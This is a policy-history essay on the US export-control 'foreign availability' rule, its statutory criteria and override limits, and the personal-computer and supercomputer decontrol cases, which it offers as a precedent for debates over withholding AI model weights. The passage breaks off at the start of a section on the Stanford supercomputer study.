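# Foreign Availability in US Export Control as a Precedent for Withholding AI Model Weights

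## What the foreign availability rule says and how an assessment works

Foreign availability is a legal finding in United States export control. The Secretary of Commerce makes it when foreign buyers can get an item comparable to a controlled American one from non-US sources, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Congress passed versions of the rule in 1977, 1979 and 1985, and the strictest gave the executive branch at most 18 months to end the foreign supply or give up the control. Some people now argue similarly that a company or country gains little by withholding an AI model if its rivals will release a comparable one. They tend to leave out several of the legal rule's conditions.

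An export control is a legal limit on sending something out of a country, usually a requirement to get a government licence first. The United States restricts weapons, certain nuclear materials, items that would help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and "dual-use" goods and technology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* (2019). Dual-use items have both civilian uses and military or similarly sensitive ones. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most dual-use controls through the Export Administration Regulations. Under the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), the chapter that now governs these controls, an "item" can be a commodity, software or technology, and an export can be an electronic transmission as well as a shipment.

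Denying an export licence works only if the buyer then goes without the item, or at least waits longer and pays more. If a Swiss firm sells the same machine, the American exporter loses a sale and the buyer ends up roughly where it would have been anyway. Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021), in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018*, warned Congress that a control may fail where foreign sources supply the item, and may also put US firms at a disadvantage.

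The usual remedy is to persuade the other suppliers to adopt the same control. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies did this through the Coordinating Committee, or COCOM, an informal body that agreed on export controls against the Soviet bloc. Its members in 1985 were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland and Spain, as John F. McKenzie noted in *The Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985*, a memorandum from the law firm Baker & McKenzie. COCOM left gaps because Switzerland, Sweden and Austria stayed outside it, and American officials suspected some members of lax enforcement. The United States also tried at times to impose stricter controls than its allies would accept. In 1982 it restricted sales of oil and gas equipment for the Soviet Union's Yamal pipeline, including foreign-made equipment with American components. The restrictions caused a quarrel with Western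 Europe, largely failed, and ended that November.

### Three statutes, 1977 to 1985

The *Export Administration Amendments of 1977* barred the President from imposing national-security controls on items that he determined were available abroad without restriction, in significant quantities and at comparable quality. He could keep a control anyway if he had adequate evidence that its absence would harm national security, but he then had to describe the evidence to Congress and open talks with the supplying governments to end the supply. The rule was weak because it depended on the President's own determination, and the clause required no official to investigate whether items were available abroad.

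Congress imposed that duty two years later in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, which required the Secretary of Commerce to review foreign availability on a continuing basis. If the Secretary found that controlled countries could in fact get an item from outside the United States, in sufficient quantity and quality to make the licence requirement ineffective, he could no longer require a licence for it while that supply lasted. Suppliers in COCOM countries counted as foreign sources. The President kept his power to overrule the finding, with no time limit. Congress also explained its commercial motive in the Act's findings, which state that export restrictions can hurt employment and the balance of payments, particularly when American restrictions go further than those of other countries.

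The Commerce Department did little to carry out this instruction. McKenzie observed that it did not propose regulations for making the determinations until March 1985, more than five years after the 1979 Act. The Act also made foreign availability harder for exporters to prove, because an applicant's word was not enough without corroboration.

In the Export Administration Amendments Act of 1985, Congress required the Secretary to accept an applicant's written claims if reasonable evidence supported them and no reliable evidence contradicted them. In McKenzie's reading, this moved the burden of proof from the exporter to the Department. Congress also created an Office of Foreign Availability inside Commerce, assigned it about a tenth of the Department's export control budget, and limited how long the President could keep a control despite a finding of foreign availability.

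The 1985 Act addressed national security as well as trade. Congress added a finding that Soviet purchases of sensitive technology had significantly strengthened the bloc's military industry. It called foreign availability "a fundamental concern" and wanted negotiators to eliminate it whenever possible. If they could not, the fallback was to lift the American control.

### The four criteria

The working rules are in Part 768 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*. An item must meet all four criteria before the Bureau can recommend a positive finding. The table defines each criterion and gives examples of evidence the Bureau has found useful.

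| Criterion | Definition | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Available-in-fact | The country produces the item, or can obtain it from a third country. | Local advertisements, sales receipts, contracts, shipping documents; an eyewitness report of the item in operation; a named company official's statement that the firm legally can and would sell; the source country's export rules |
| Non-US source | The supplier is a person located outside US jurisdiction. | Names of foreign manufacturers; a report that a manufacturer has no financial or administrative link to a US company; component lists and schematics; a foreign patent |
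| Sufficient quantity | The amount would make the US control, or the licence denial, ineffective in achieving its purpose. For a controlled country, it must meet that country's military needs, so that US exports would make no significant contribution to its military potential. | Serial production; civilian use abroad; inventories; spare factory capacity; an informed estimate of the country's needs; a world market analysis |
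| Comparable quality | The foreign item has the characteristics given for the US item on the Commerce Control List (the list of controlled dual-use items) and is alike in key respects. These include what it does, the technical approach behind it, its performance levels, how easily users can maintain it, how long it lasts, and anything else that bears on why the United States controls the item. | A sample; operating manuals; users' records; a comparative evaluation by an independent laboratory or recognised expert; proof that the two items are interchangeable |

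The words "in fact" limit the test to supply that already exists. Nearly all the listed evidence consists of traces that an existing product leaves in a market, and none of the examples is a forecast that a foreign firm will build an equivalent next year. Congress dealt with expected supply separately. Under the 1979 Act, a President who had reason to believe that a controlled item might become available from other countries, and that talks could prevent it, had to open those talks promptly. Only actual supply led to decontrol, meaning the removal of the licence requirement. The one partial exception arose when an exporter contested a licence denial. The Secretary then had to judge whether the buyer would be able to get the item elsewhere if the denial stood, but only for a particular sale to a particular country.

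For countries outside the controlled group, the Bureau ordinarily disregards items that a buyer can get only under a national-security licence, or something comparable, from a government that cooperates with the United States. Such a buyer faces much the same hurdle there as in the United States.

The source criterion concerns dependence on the United States as well as location. An exporter should state how much the foreign item depends on American technology and give the value of any controlled American parts in it, presumably because the US government can still cut off the supply of a foreign machine that needs licensed American components.

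For a controlled country, the Bureau assesses quantity by comparing foreign supply with what that country's armed forces need, which can be far less than a civilian market would absorb. This explains why its examples include evidence that foreign countries are *not* trying to buy the item in the West, since a government that already has enough has no reason to buy more.

The 1985 Act replaced the phrase "sufficient quality" with "comparable quality". A foreign machine that was good enough for a military purpose but well short of the American one could plausibly have qualified under the older wording, but has a weaker claim under the newer one. Whether two products are comparable depends largely on the last item in the definition, the attributes relevant to the control's purpose. If that purpose depends on speed, two computers of equal speed are comparable in the respect that matters most,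 though the Bureau would still look at how long each lasts and who can repair it. Congress also allowed the Secretary to weigh cost, spare parts, maintenance programmes and scale of production.

The Bureau expects several types of evidence for each criterion. It distinguishes "reasonable" evidence, which is relevant and credible, from "reliable" evidence, which must also be dependable.

### From submission to determination

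Any exporter or technical advisory committee can file a foreign availability submission. Each committee is a group of industry and government experts assigned to a class of products. A committee can certify availability only to controlled countries. The Secretary can also open a case without a request.

An exporter can request two kinds of assessment. A *denied licence assessment* reviews a single refused sale. The exporter must file within 90 days of the denial, and a successful claim applies only to the items, countries and quantities in the application. A *decontrol assessment* reviews the control itself and can be requested at any time.

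The Bureau of Industry and Security first checks whether the submission has enough evidence to suggest that foreign availability may exist. If it doesn't, Part 768 directs staff to look for more, but in practice, under the Bureau's *Foreign Availability Assessments Q&A Guidance*, they return an unsupported claim with reasons. The time limit for the assessment starts only when the Bureau accepts the case. The Bureau then publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and collects information from the Departments of Defense and State, the intelligence agencies, industry and foreign governments. This information includes an analysis of the target country's military needs. Other agencies can comment on the drafts, but the Secretary of Commerce makes the determination.

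The deadlines in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 768.7 Procedures*, as of June 2026, depend on who brought the case. For a claimant's submission, the Secretary has 4 months from the start of the assessment to decide, and must notify the claimant and send the result for publication within 5 months. For an advisory committee's certification, the Secretary has 90 days and must report to the committee and to Congress. Cases that the Secretary opens have no deadline. The regulation counts the committee's 90 days from the Bureau's acceptance of the certification, whereas Congress in 1985 counted them from the certification itself, so the Bureau can gain some time by delaying acceptance.

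After a positive finding for a controlled country, the State Department takes the proposal to the allies, who have up to 4 months to review it. The regulation still refers to "the former COCOM regime", while the Bureau's guidance refers to negotiations with the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser export control group that succeeded COCOM. An exporter whose claim is rejected can appeal within the Commerce Department.

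### The national security override

The President can keep the control in place for 6 months despite the Secretary's finding if he decides that removing the control would harm national security. During that time the government must actively negotiate with the countries where the foreign supply originates. It must also publish the finding, the President's decision, a short statement of his reasons and an estimate of the economic cost.

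He can extend the 6 months by up to 12 more if he certifies to Congress, before the first period runs out, that the talks are making progress, and determines that the absence of the control would still be detrimental. After that, if the talks have ended the foreign supply, the control stays, and the Bureau drops the licence requirement for exports to any country that agreed to cut off the supply. If the supply remains, the Bureau must remove the licence requirement for the destinations that the assessment covered.

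Nobody can appeal the President's override, and it lasts at most a year and a half. The 1977 and 1979 laws already required him to seek negotiations, though he could keep a control in place indefinitely if they failed. The 1985 time limit gave the rule its force. It allowed for the possibility that foreign supply was a temporary problem that diplomacy could fix, but still required the executive to show results.

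### Conditions around a finding, and limits on its reach

Three less familiar provisions of Part 768 affect how far a finding goes.

One provision stops exporters from dismantling a control piece by piece. Under the Bureau's rule, the Secretary will not approve a denied licence on foreign availability grounds if the approval would itself make the control ineffective. Otherwise, a country that needed a thousand machines and could find only a few hundred outside the United States could get the rest through a series of small American licences, none of them important on its own.

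Under the provision on less sophisticated items, when the Secretary frees an item because of foreign availability, he also frees similar items whose performance and other controlled attributes do not exceed those of the freed item. Without this provision, the government could require a license to export a slow computer but not a fast one.

Findings can also be reversed. If new evidence shows that a foreign supply has ended, or that one now exists where the Bureau had found none, the Bureau can reassess availability and the Secretary can change the control, so decontrol does not create a permanent right to export.

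The rule applies only to national-security controls, and the Bureau expressly excludes certain encryption items that are controlled for that reason. Many items are subject to more than one kind of control, so the government can still refuse an export for foreign-policy reasons after the Secretary finds foreign availability. Foreign supply also matters for foreign-policy controls, but less. Under the 1985 Act, the President had to conclude that such a control was likely to achieve its purpose given what other countries sold. The version in the United States Code (1994) advised him to try diplomatic alternatives first when the target country could buy elsewhere at little cost. The difference makes sense because a government may refuse to sell police equipment to an abusive regime simply to avoid being the seller, even when it knows someone else will sell it. The four criteria don't cover that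 reason, since they measure only whether a control keeps a capability out of someone's hands.

The 1979 and 1985 Acts also made an exception for misconduct. The Secretary had to cut off a buyer that diverted controlled goods to unauthorised uses, even if the buyer could get the same goods elsewhere.

### The rule since 2018

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 repealed most of the 1979 Act, including the section with the foreign availability rule. According to the law firm Akin Gump in *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls on Emerging and Foundational Technologies*, one motive was to give the export regulations a permanent statutory basis. Earlier statutes had expiry dates, and when those statutes lapsed, Presidents kept the regulations in force under emergency powers.

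The rule that remains in the United States Code requires the Secretary to set up a process to assess whether a foreign item is comparable in quality to a controlled one and available in quantities that make the control ineffective, "including a mechanism to address that disparity". The quality and quantity tests resemble those in the older law. However, the provision does not require decontrol, set a deadline or limit how long a President can keep a control in place. The "mechanism" could as easily be a negotiation as the removal of a licence requirement.

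Part 768 was still in the Export Administration Regulations in June 2026, although the sections of the 1979 Act that it cites as its authority have been repealed. The 2018 Act defines the Regulations to include the text in force on 13 August 2018, which contained Part 768. The rule's text has barely changed, but its legal basis is weaker than it was in 1985. Its detailed commitments, including the 18-month limit on an override, now rest on a regulation that the executive branch can amend after notifying two congressional committees. An exporter who thought the Department had ignored these commitments would also have trouble in court, because Congress exempted these functions from the general statute on judicial review of agencies.

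Congress kept the underlying idea as policy. In the Act's policy statement, it describes unilateral controls on items widely available from foreign sources as "generally" less effective, and says they should be used only to protect specific national-security and foreign-policy interests. It describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind. The statement is advice to use unilateral controls sparingly, and officials can still impose one they think is worth having.

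The difference shows in how the 2018 Act treats emerging technologies that the government judges essential to national security. The State Department must propose that the relevant multilateral group control them too. If the group has not done so after three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national-security concerns justify keeping the American control alone. The control can therefore continue even if other suppliers don't adopt similar ones, a failure that would have ended it under the 1985 rules.

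Exporters rarely use the procedure. A 2020 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's page about the programme lists a single assessment, of plasma etching equipment for chip-making, which ran from September 2014 to February 2015. In *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* (2016), the Department of Commerce expected two submissions, each taking 255 hours of work. That figure is an estimate for a paperwork review, not a count of actual cases, but it suggests that officials expected little use. The text of Part 768 is also out of date. Its list of controlled countries still includes Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania, which have long been NATO members, and its list of items eligible for a faster licensing track is blank.

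### The question about model weights

The AI argument applies this reasoning to *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, which the drafters of 1985 did not have in mind. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model without the developer's help. An *open-weight model* has weights that anyone can download, while users can reach a *closed-weight model* only through its developer's service. Developers and officials debating a release often discuss its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow. If an equally capable model is already free to download, the marginal risk of releasing another may be small, however dangerous the capability is.

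Marginal risk and foreign availability both depend on what a would-be user could get anyway, but an estimate of marginal risk counts every existing model, including American ones, while a foreign availability finding counts only what comes from non-US sources. The decision-maker can also differ. The export rule limits what a government may forbid other people to sell, and it does not limit a company's choice about whether to publish its own weights. Anyone applying the precedent to AI weights therefore has to answer a question that Congress did not put to the Commerce Department: what does *unilateral restraint*, withholding one's own weights when rivals have not promised to withhold theirs, still achieve if rivals have released comparable weights or are expected to?

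## Personal computers and the first assessments, 1983 to 1989

The Commerce Department began a foreign availability programme in 1983 and turned it into a separate office in November 1985, as Congress had ordered. By May 1987 the office had 19 staff and a budget of about $1.2 million a year. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, then reviewed the programme and reported in *Export Controls* (1988) that it was slow and had freed very little from export controls.

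By July 1987, Commerce had begun 35 formal assessments and completed nine. The nine took 16 months on average, against a standard of 90 days, and one of the unfinished cases had been open for almost four years. Two of the nine ended in decontrol, one for automatic wafer saws and one for a type of infrared laser detector. In three more, concerning floppy disks and two kinds of laboratory spectrometer, Commerce reread its rules and decided that exporters did not need a licence. It found no foreign availability in the other four and kept the controls on hard disk drives, aerial film, office switching systems and a machine for aligning patterns in chip-making.

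Commerce replied that it had actually completed 24 assessments for decontrol. That count included every case that had left the office, even some on which the department had published nothing, although only a published decision made a difference to exporters.

Companies made little use of the programme. Ten of the 35 assessments came from industry submissions, and seven of those ten began only after March 1987. Company officials told GAO that firms would not use the programme unless it led to findings and decontrol. The first decontrol took full effect in March 1987, which may explain the new interest.

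### Wafer saws and the argument over evidence

A wafer saw cuts a finished silicon wafer into separate chips. Commerce published its finding that the Soviet bloc could get such saws elsewhere on 8 July 1986, and six days later it dropped the licence requirement for sales within the non-communist world. Removing the controls on sales to the bloc took another eight months. The United States had promised its COCOM partners to control the saws, and the 1985 Act did not explain how a finding of foreign availability should fit with that promise. The administration's policy, which GAO supported, was to get the allies' agreement first. The American delegation waited two of the eight months for its instructions because Commerce and Defense could not agree on the cables. COCOM then agreed, and Commerce published the final notice on 18 March 1987.

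Commerce and Defense often disagreed. Commerce staff told GAO that Defense frequently disputed draft findings of foreign availability and had never opposed a negative one. This was probably partly because each department was defending its own mission, but good evidence was also hard to get. The best proof would have been the foreign manufacturer's component costs and sales records, together with figures for the Soviet military's needs. The manufacturer and the Soviet buyer held that information, and neither had any reason to give it to the US government.

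Commerce therefore worked from manufacturers' brochures, user accounts and industry studies. It assumed a product was of non-US origin unless it found clear evidence of controlled American parts. According to Defense, Commerce also treated a foreign product as comparable if it did the same job, without comparing detailed specifications. On quantity, Defense complained that Commerce cited large-scale production or civilian use in the bloc as evidence that military needs had been or could be met, without measuring either.

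These are fair complaints, but Defense had little evidence to offer in place of what it criticised. GAO examined Defense's submissions in two disputed cases and found them generally inconclusive. They relied mainly on what Defense's engineers knew and what outside consultants told the department. Neither department fully shared its files. Commerce would let Defense staff read case files at its offices but refused to photocopy all of them, and Defense said it lacked the people to go and read them.

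The 1985 Act required Commerce to consult Defense but not to get its agreement. GAO thought Commerce was reluctant in practice to publish over Defense's objections. One positive draft was still unpublished more than three years after Defense responded to it. Commerce denied being reluctant, though it had asked Congress to amend the Act to make clear that the Secretary did not need other agencies' approval.

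### The first personal computers, 1987

In early 1987, almost any computer more powerful than a pocket calculator or a video game machine needed a licence for export to the Soviet bloc. American manufacturers asked Commerce to study the world supply of 16-bit personal computers, which process 16 binary digits at a time. *U.S. Mulls Easing 16-Bit Computer Export Controls* (Lachica, 1987) reported their complaint that Japan and other allies issued licences faster, while firms in Taiwan and Singapore sold equivalent machines without restriction. American companies that wanted to ship more than ten units had to wait for approval from Washington and then from COCOM in Paris.

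Commerce concluded that foreign availability existed, and Defense asked for the national security override, but President Reagan declined to use it. In a memorandum of 29 June 1987, the White House told the Secretary of Commerce to start decontrolling 16-bit microcomputers, jig grinders (precision machine tools) and wire bonders (which attach fine wires between a chip and its package). These were the first cases in which a President had ruled on the override. According to Commerce, Defense then went back to the National Security Council to ask that the President reconsider.

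By August, Defense officials said the same computers had minimal military value. Sanger (1987), in *Computer Export Bar Is Eased*, reported that COCOM would raise its limit on "processing data rate", a measure of how much data a computer could handle, from 2 to 6.5. IBM's XT, which scored about 5.2, and every Apple II now fell below the limit, while all Macintoshes stayed above it. IBM had already stopped making the XT. Stephen Bryen, who ran the Pentagon's export control office, said that "the Russians don't want to buy machines, they want to build machines", and that the United States would not give them the tools to do so.

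The Pentagon took its new position partly to bargain with the allies. Congress was outraged that spring by the discovery that a subsidiary of Toshiba, the Japanese electronics company, had sold propeller-making equipment to a Soviet shipyard. Lachica reported that the Pentagon was willing to ease controls on simple computers if the allies promised to watch more sensitive goods more closely.

The foreign availability rule only partly explains why the XT was decontrolled. The assessment forced the question up to the President, who decided against the Pentagon, but COCOM made the change in October 1987 as part of a broader review of computers. Commerce still had not published a finding at the time of GAO's report, because its lawyers and Defense were holding it up over the regulatory wording. Two years later, by contrast, Commerce published its finding before taking it to COCOM.

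### The finding of July 1989

The 1987 change left out the machines that offices were then buying, many of which were copies of the IBM AT, built around Intel's faster 80286 processor. In February 1988 the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that Commerce was negotiating with the allies to free more Apple and IBM computers and hoped to finish by the summer. Freeing them took until July 1989 and involved an 18-month inter-agency review, throughout which Defense argued that the restrictions should stay.

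In December 1988 a National Research Council panel recommended lifting controls on most computers but keeping them on supercomputers. It also warned that countries outside any effective multilateral control would become more important suppliers to the bloc (Associated Press 1988). Commerce officials said the panel's report influenced the new Secretary of Commerce, Robert Mosbacher, according to *Removing Controls on PCs Revives Worries on Exports* (AIP, *Physics Today*, September 1989).

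On 18 July 1989, Mosbacher announced his finding that AT-class computers were available from 70 vendors in 11 countries outside COCOM, including Taiwan, India, Brazil and China. Michael Liikala, a Commerce official, told the Los Angeles Times (*Cheney Raps Easing of Computer Curbs to Soviets*) that the department also had evidence that the machines were already being assembled in Hungary and Czechoslovakia, two Soviet-bloc countries to which the United States was refusing to sell them.

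Mosbacher also argued that the decision would help one of America's most competitive industries and strengthen export control by removing a restriction that many scientists and businesspeople thought futile. Senator John Heinz had made a similar argument two years earlier in *U.S. Export Policy and National Security* (Heinz and Bryen 1987), a public debate with the Pentagon's export control chief. Heinz said that if the United States insisted on controlling goods that anyone could buy in an electronics shop, its allies would doubt that it was serious about its other controls.

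Because the decision was a foreign availability finding rather than a formal change of export policy, it did not need the Pentagon's approval. The statute gave that judgement to the Secretary of Commerce, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that Mosbacher could therefore act without notifying the Defense Department or the President in advance. Defense could not veto the finding, but it did have a say in the 18-month review. Kelley (1989), in *PC Glasnost*, reported that Commerce left laptops out of the assessment because the Pentagon insisted.

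The next day Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told reporters that he had not approved the decision, contrary to some published reports. He said the computers would give the Soviets "significant capabilities they do not now possess", some of them military. He would have preferred to lift controls only on less sophisticated machines. An adviser said Cheney was also shocked by how Commerce had handled the decision.

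President Bush could still have used the override, but the White House said he supported Mosbacher. An aide to Defense Secretary Cheney told Time that Cheney would not ask Bush to reverse the decision.

### What the August order freed

The finding ended the licence requirement for sales to non-communist countries. Mosbacher again needed COCOM's agreement to allow sales to the Soviet bloc, but the United States had been the only one of its 17 members to object to them. Some European governments wanted to go much further than he had proposed. The final order took effect on 15 August 1989 and was broader than the July announcement, according to *U.S. Adds Laptop Computers to Listing Of Products That Can Be Sold* (Lachica, 1989).

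| Type of computer | Position for the Soviet bloc from 15 August 1989 |
|---|---|
| AT-class desktops and the Macintosh Plus | No licence needed |
| IBM PS/2 Model 50 and its copies | No licence needed; added in August |
| Laptops and other portables for normal office use | No licence needed; added in August |
| Machines with Intel's 80386 processor, and the Macintosh II | Still controlled |
| Stand-alone graphics workstations | Still controlled, even if no more powerful than a freed desktop |
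| Military versions of portable computers | Still banned |

The order also set technical limits, which AIP gives as 39 megabits of connected main storage (about 5 megabytes) and 1,320 megabits of total capacity (165 megabytes), in stand-alone machines of the kind found in homes and offices. Exporters had to ship complete systems so that buyers could not order parts for other uses.

Time described the 80386 machines and the Macintosh II only as top-of-the-line models. The way the rule works suggests a fuller explanation of why they stayed controlled. A finding covers nothing more advanced than the product assessed, and Commerce had assessed the AT class. It had told GAO in 1987 that a positive finding often meant redrawing a control's technical limits to release only the items found to be available. The 80386 was the next class up, and Commerce could keep it controlled without showing that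 foreign firms couldn't supply it, as long as nobody had established that they could.

Military usefulness must have mattered too, because the workstations, which designers and engineers used for graphics, stayed under control even when their computing power was the same. In 1986 a dealer shipped 40 workstations made by Tektronix, an American company, toward the bloc through Belgium and Vienna, and most of the equipment got through before US officials broke up the scheme. The Pentagon said at the time that some Tektronix models, with additions and the right software, could help design nuclear weapons.

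### Did the computers meet the criteria?

The evidence that AT-class machines were available-in-fact looks solid. Steven Popper, a RAND Corporation economist who studied technology in the bloc, told the Los Angeles Times that the Soviets had already been able to get AT-type equipment (*U.S. PC Makers See No Immediate Surge in Soviet Bloc Sales*). Simon-Carves, a British engineering firm, also had a $450 million contract for a factory in Soviet Armenia that might one day make 25,000 industrial microcomputers a year, and the British government refused to submit the deal to COCOM. But the plant was not due to open until 1991, so its output could not support a finding of foreign availability in 1989.

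It is also fairly easy to accept that the Taiwanese machines were of comparable quality. A copy of the AT was valuable because it could do what an AT did. The machines assembled in Eastern Europe may have been worse, since the bloc had a poor record of making computers, but the finding did not depend on them alone.

The requirement for a non-US source was less straightforward than the press coverage suggested. An AT copy needed Intel's 80286 or an equivalent chip, so foreign manufacturers were building on an American design. If Commerce followed the practice that GAO had described, it would have treated the machines as foreign unless it had clear evidence that they contained controlled American components. That was a reasonable way to handle a product with dozens of makers, but it meant that a foreign computer could pass the test while depending heavily on technology that began in the United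 States.

Cheney's best argument concerns quantity, and it is stronger than some of the examples his side used. One former official pointed out that American forces in Europe used the Apple II to plan targets for tactical nuclear weapons. That example argued against a decision already made, because Washington and the other COCOM members had agreed in 1987 to free the whole Apple II line.

Former and current Pentagon officials made a stronger argument about networks. They said a single office computer adds almost nothing to an army, but thousands of compatible, networked machines can speed up research, track supplies and carry messages between units. If the military value comes from having many machines, it matters a great deal whether the Soviets could buy in bulk or had to collect them a few at a time. Defense officials had been making the general point since at least 1984. In *U.S. Argues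 for Curb on Western Exports Of Personal Computers*, they conceded that some computers would always get through but said this was no reason to stop trying to block big shipments.

The American veto in COCOM strengthens this argument. As long as Washington objected, the rule bound Japanese and West European manufacturers as well as American ones. Lifting the rule would let the bloc buy from the whole Western industry, presumably with manuals, repairs and spare parts. Bryen had argued in the 1987 debate that computer sales could do as much harm as the Toshiba machines and that the harm was harder to see, because the equipment disappeared into Soviet industry. The former official quoted by the Los Angeles Times feared that the Soviets would use these computers to build better ones.

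However, the foreign supply was substantial. In 1987, small factories in Taiwan and Hong Kong were already making hundreds of thousands of copies of the earlier IBM PC. The legal test for a controlled country also covers only military needs. The market research firm Dataquest put the potential Soviet market at 20 million personal computers, while estimates of the number already in the country were around 300,000, or 1.5 per cent of that market. The finding would have failed badly if the test had been civilian demand, but an army that could claim the first few tens of thousands of machines might have had all it wanted.

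The Soviets' shortage of foreign currency limited what they could buy from any seller, and Popper thought that in some countries paying for the machines was as hard as finding them. American sales could still have helped the buyer a little by offering more choice for the same money. The restriction to stand-alone machines partly addressed the worry about networks, though a buyer could presumably connect them after delivery.

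The finding looks reasonable on balance, though quantity is its least certain part. The regulation requires comparing how many computers the sellers could deliver to the bloc with how many the Soviet armed forces needed. The publicly reported figures, 70 vendors and 11 countries, include neither number. Defense had complained about the same gap in 1987, but Cheney's side did not offer a number either.

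### Sales and military effects

The industry expected little from the decision. Dataquest forecast that Western sales of personal computers to the Soviet Union would double within a year but remain low. An Apple spokeswoman did not expect much effect on the company. Popper called the immediate impact mainly symbolic.

A speaker in *Russian Computing* (1991) gave what he called a very rough estimate that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500,000 personal computers, including 150,000 to 200,000 of the IBM type. The estimate doesn't show where the machines came from. GAO (1990) found that licence applications for exports, apparently to the Soviet Union, rose from 1,110 in 1987 to 1,813 in 1989. Those applications covered goods that still needed a licence, so the increase shows growing interest in trade but doesn't measure sales of the decontrolled computers.

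The military effect is harder still to establish. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), the report of an expert panel on export controls, found that Soviet-bloc efforts to buy Western technology legally for military systems did not change overall in the late 1980s, and that illegal diversion continued through 1990. Cheney was right that the Soviet military was still looking for Western technology after relations improved. But the panel's findings concern what the bloc was trying to acquire, and don't show whether AT-class computers strengthened its forces.

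### The rule and the thaw

Mosbacher's announcement came just after Bush returned from Poland and Hungary, where he had promised more trade in high technology. The Soviet army had left Afghanistan, and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms were under way. AIP treated the computer decision as part of this change in policy, and the foreign availability rule may not have influenced the decision much.

The 1987 case suggests that the rule itself had some influence, since Reagan refused the Pentagon's request to override Commerce's finding on 16-bit machines. But Congress was pushing the same way. Despite the outrage over Toshiba, both houses passed bills that year to end a licence requirement if Commerce took too long to decide an exporter's claim of foreign availability. The rule also produced no finding on AT-class machines in 1988. The law did not change when the new administration took office in January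 1989, yet the Los Angeles Times called Mosbacher's decision a reversal of Reagan policy. Foreign supply was probably still growing in those months, but the people making the decision had also changed.

The later relaxations owed more to politics. In December 1989 Mosbacher said that the government might release technology above the middle level for Eastern Europe but would have to be "very careful" with the Soviet Union, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-East Bloc Talks Target High-Tech Exports to Soviets*. In March 1990 the Pentagon gave up reviewing sales of less advanced mainframes. Mosbacher attributed this to changing East-West relations, but some industry experts quoted in The New York Times' *U.S. Easing On Exports Of Computers* (1990) thought the Pentagon was giving way to Congress, which was revising the export laws and could have taken away much of the Pentagon's power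 to block sales.

Two months later, Bush proposed a complete overhaul of COCOM's list. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Modifications of Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1990) said the United States wanted to drop 30 of the 120 categories and substantially reduce 13 more. The White House mentioned that personal computers were available everywhere, but its review had started from changes in Eastern Europe and the Pentagon's analysis of which technologies mattered most for weapons. For computers, it proposed a processing data rate limit of 275, about forty times the 1987 limit. COCOM eased its rules significantly that July. Tech Monitor reported that COCOM's next revision, which took effect in September 1991, freed 32-bit microcomputers, the class that the 1989 order had kept under control.

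If Bush had sided with Cheney in July 1989, the override would have lasted until January 1991 at most, and only if talks to end the foreign supply were making progress. That would have been difficult with 11 supplier countries, and hardly possible with Hungary and Czechoslovakia, themselves targets of the control. So the law would probably have ended controls on the AT within 18 months, whatever the state of East-West relations. The thaw would probably have ended them too, through the COCOM changes of mid-1990. If so, the finding gained American exporters about a year.

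## High-performance computers, 1993 to 2002

By 1989 dozens of firms outside COCOM sold office computers, but far fewer firms made supercomputers. The leading supercomputer makers were American and Japanese, so the United States could hope to control the supply by agreement with Japan alone, and the two governments reached an agreement in 1984. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) describes how they coordinated their export licences for a list of about ten of the fastest machines. The governments did not publish the terms, and American manufacturers came to believe that Japanese firms faced a looser standard.

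In 1991 the two governments replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 MTOPS and gave each other 30 days to review licence applications. Buyers in countries that worried the two governments had to accept strict safeguards, which could include 24-hour surveillance and software that recorded the computer's activity.

### MTOPS and the four country tiers

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. COCOM adopted the measure in 1990 to rank slow and fast computers on a single scale. A machine's rating depends on how many operations its processors can perform each second, the length of the numbers they work on and, to a lesser extent, how quickly data moves inside the machine. The rating does not account for software, so two computers with the same rating can take very different times to solve the same problem. GAO put a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium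 II chip, an ordinary machine in 1998, at about 408 MTOPS.

Under a threshold rule, the exporter calculates the computer's rating and applies for a licence if it exceeds the limit for the buyer's country. Officials and exporters can use such a rule without studying each machine's possible uses. But the limit stays fixed while computers get faster, so a threshold that once covered only supercomputers will eventually cover office machines.

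The United States therefore had to keep raising its limits. The limit for ordinary computers rose from 12.5 to 67 MTOPS in the early 1990s. In September 1993, as part of a plan to promote exports, the Clinton administration proposed raising the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. It needed Japan's agreement first, and the two governments settled on 1,500 MTOPS, which the Commerce Department adopted in February 1994.

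President Clinton announced a larger change in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers by how much each worried American officials.

| Tier | Countries | Rule from January 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | No licence at any level |
| 2 | Latin America, South Korea, much of South-East Asia, Poland, Hungary, South Africa and others | Licence above 10,000 MTOPS |
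| 3 | Russia and the rest of the former Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan, the Middle East and others | Licence above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers, and above 7,000 for everyone else |
| 4 | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Virtual embargo |

Under these rules an American firm could ship a computer rated at 5,000 MTOPS to a bank in France, Brazil or Russia without a licence, but needed a licence to ship the same computer to a Russian weapons laboratory. The firm was responsible for finding out which kind of buyer it had.

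The administration made this change without a formal finding of foreign availability. GAO noted that the President could relax a control without analyzing foreign supply. The statute required a finding only when someone used foreign availability to compel the government to relax one. The Commerce and Defense Departments had instead commissioned the Stanford University study by Goodman and his co-authors, who had about three months to complete it.

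### Why the Stanford authors called the machines uncontrollable

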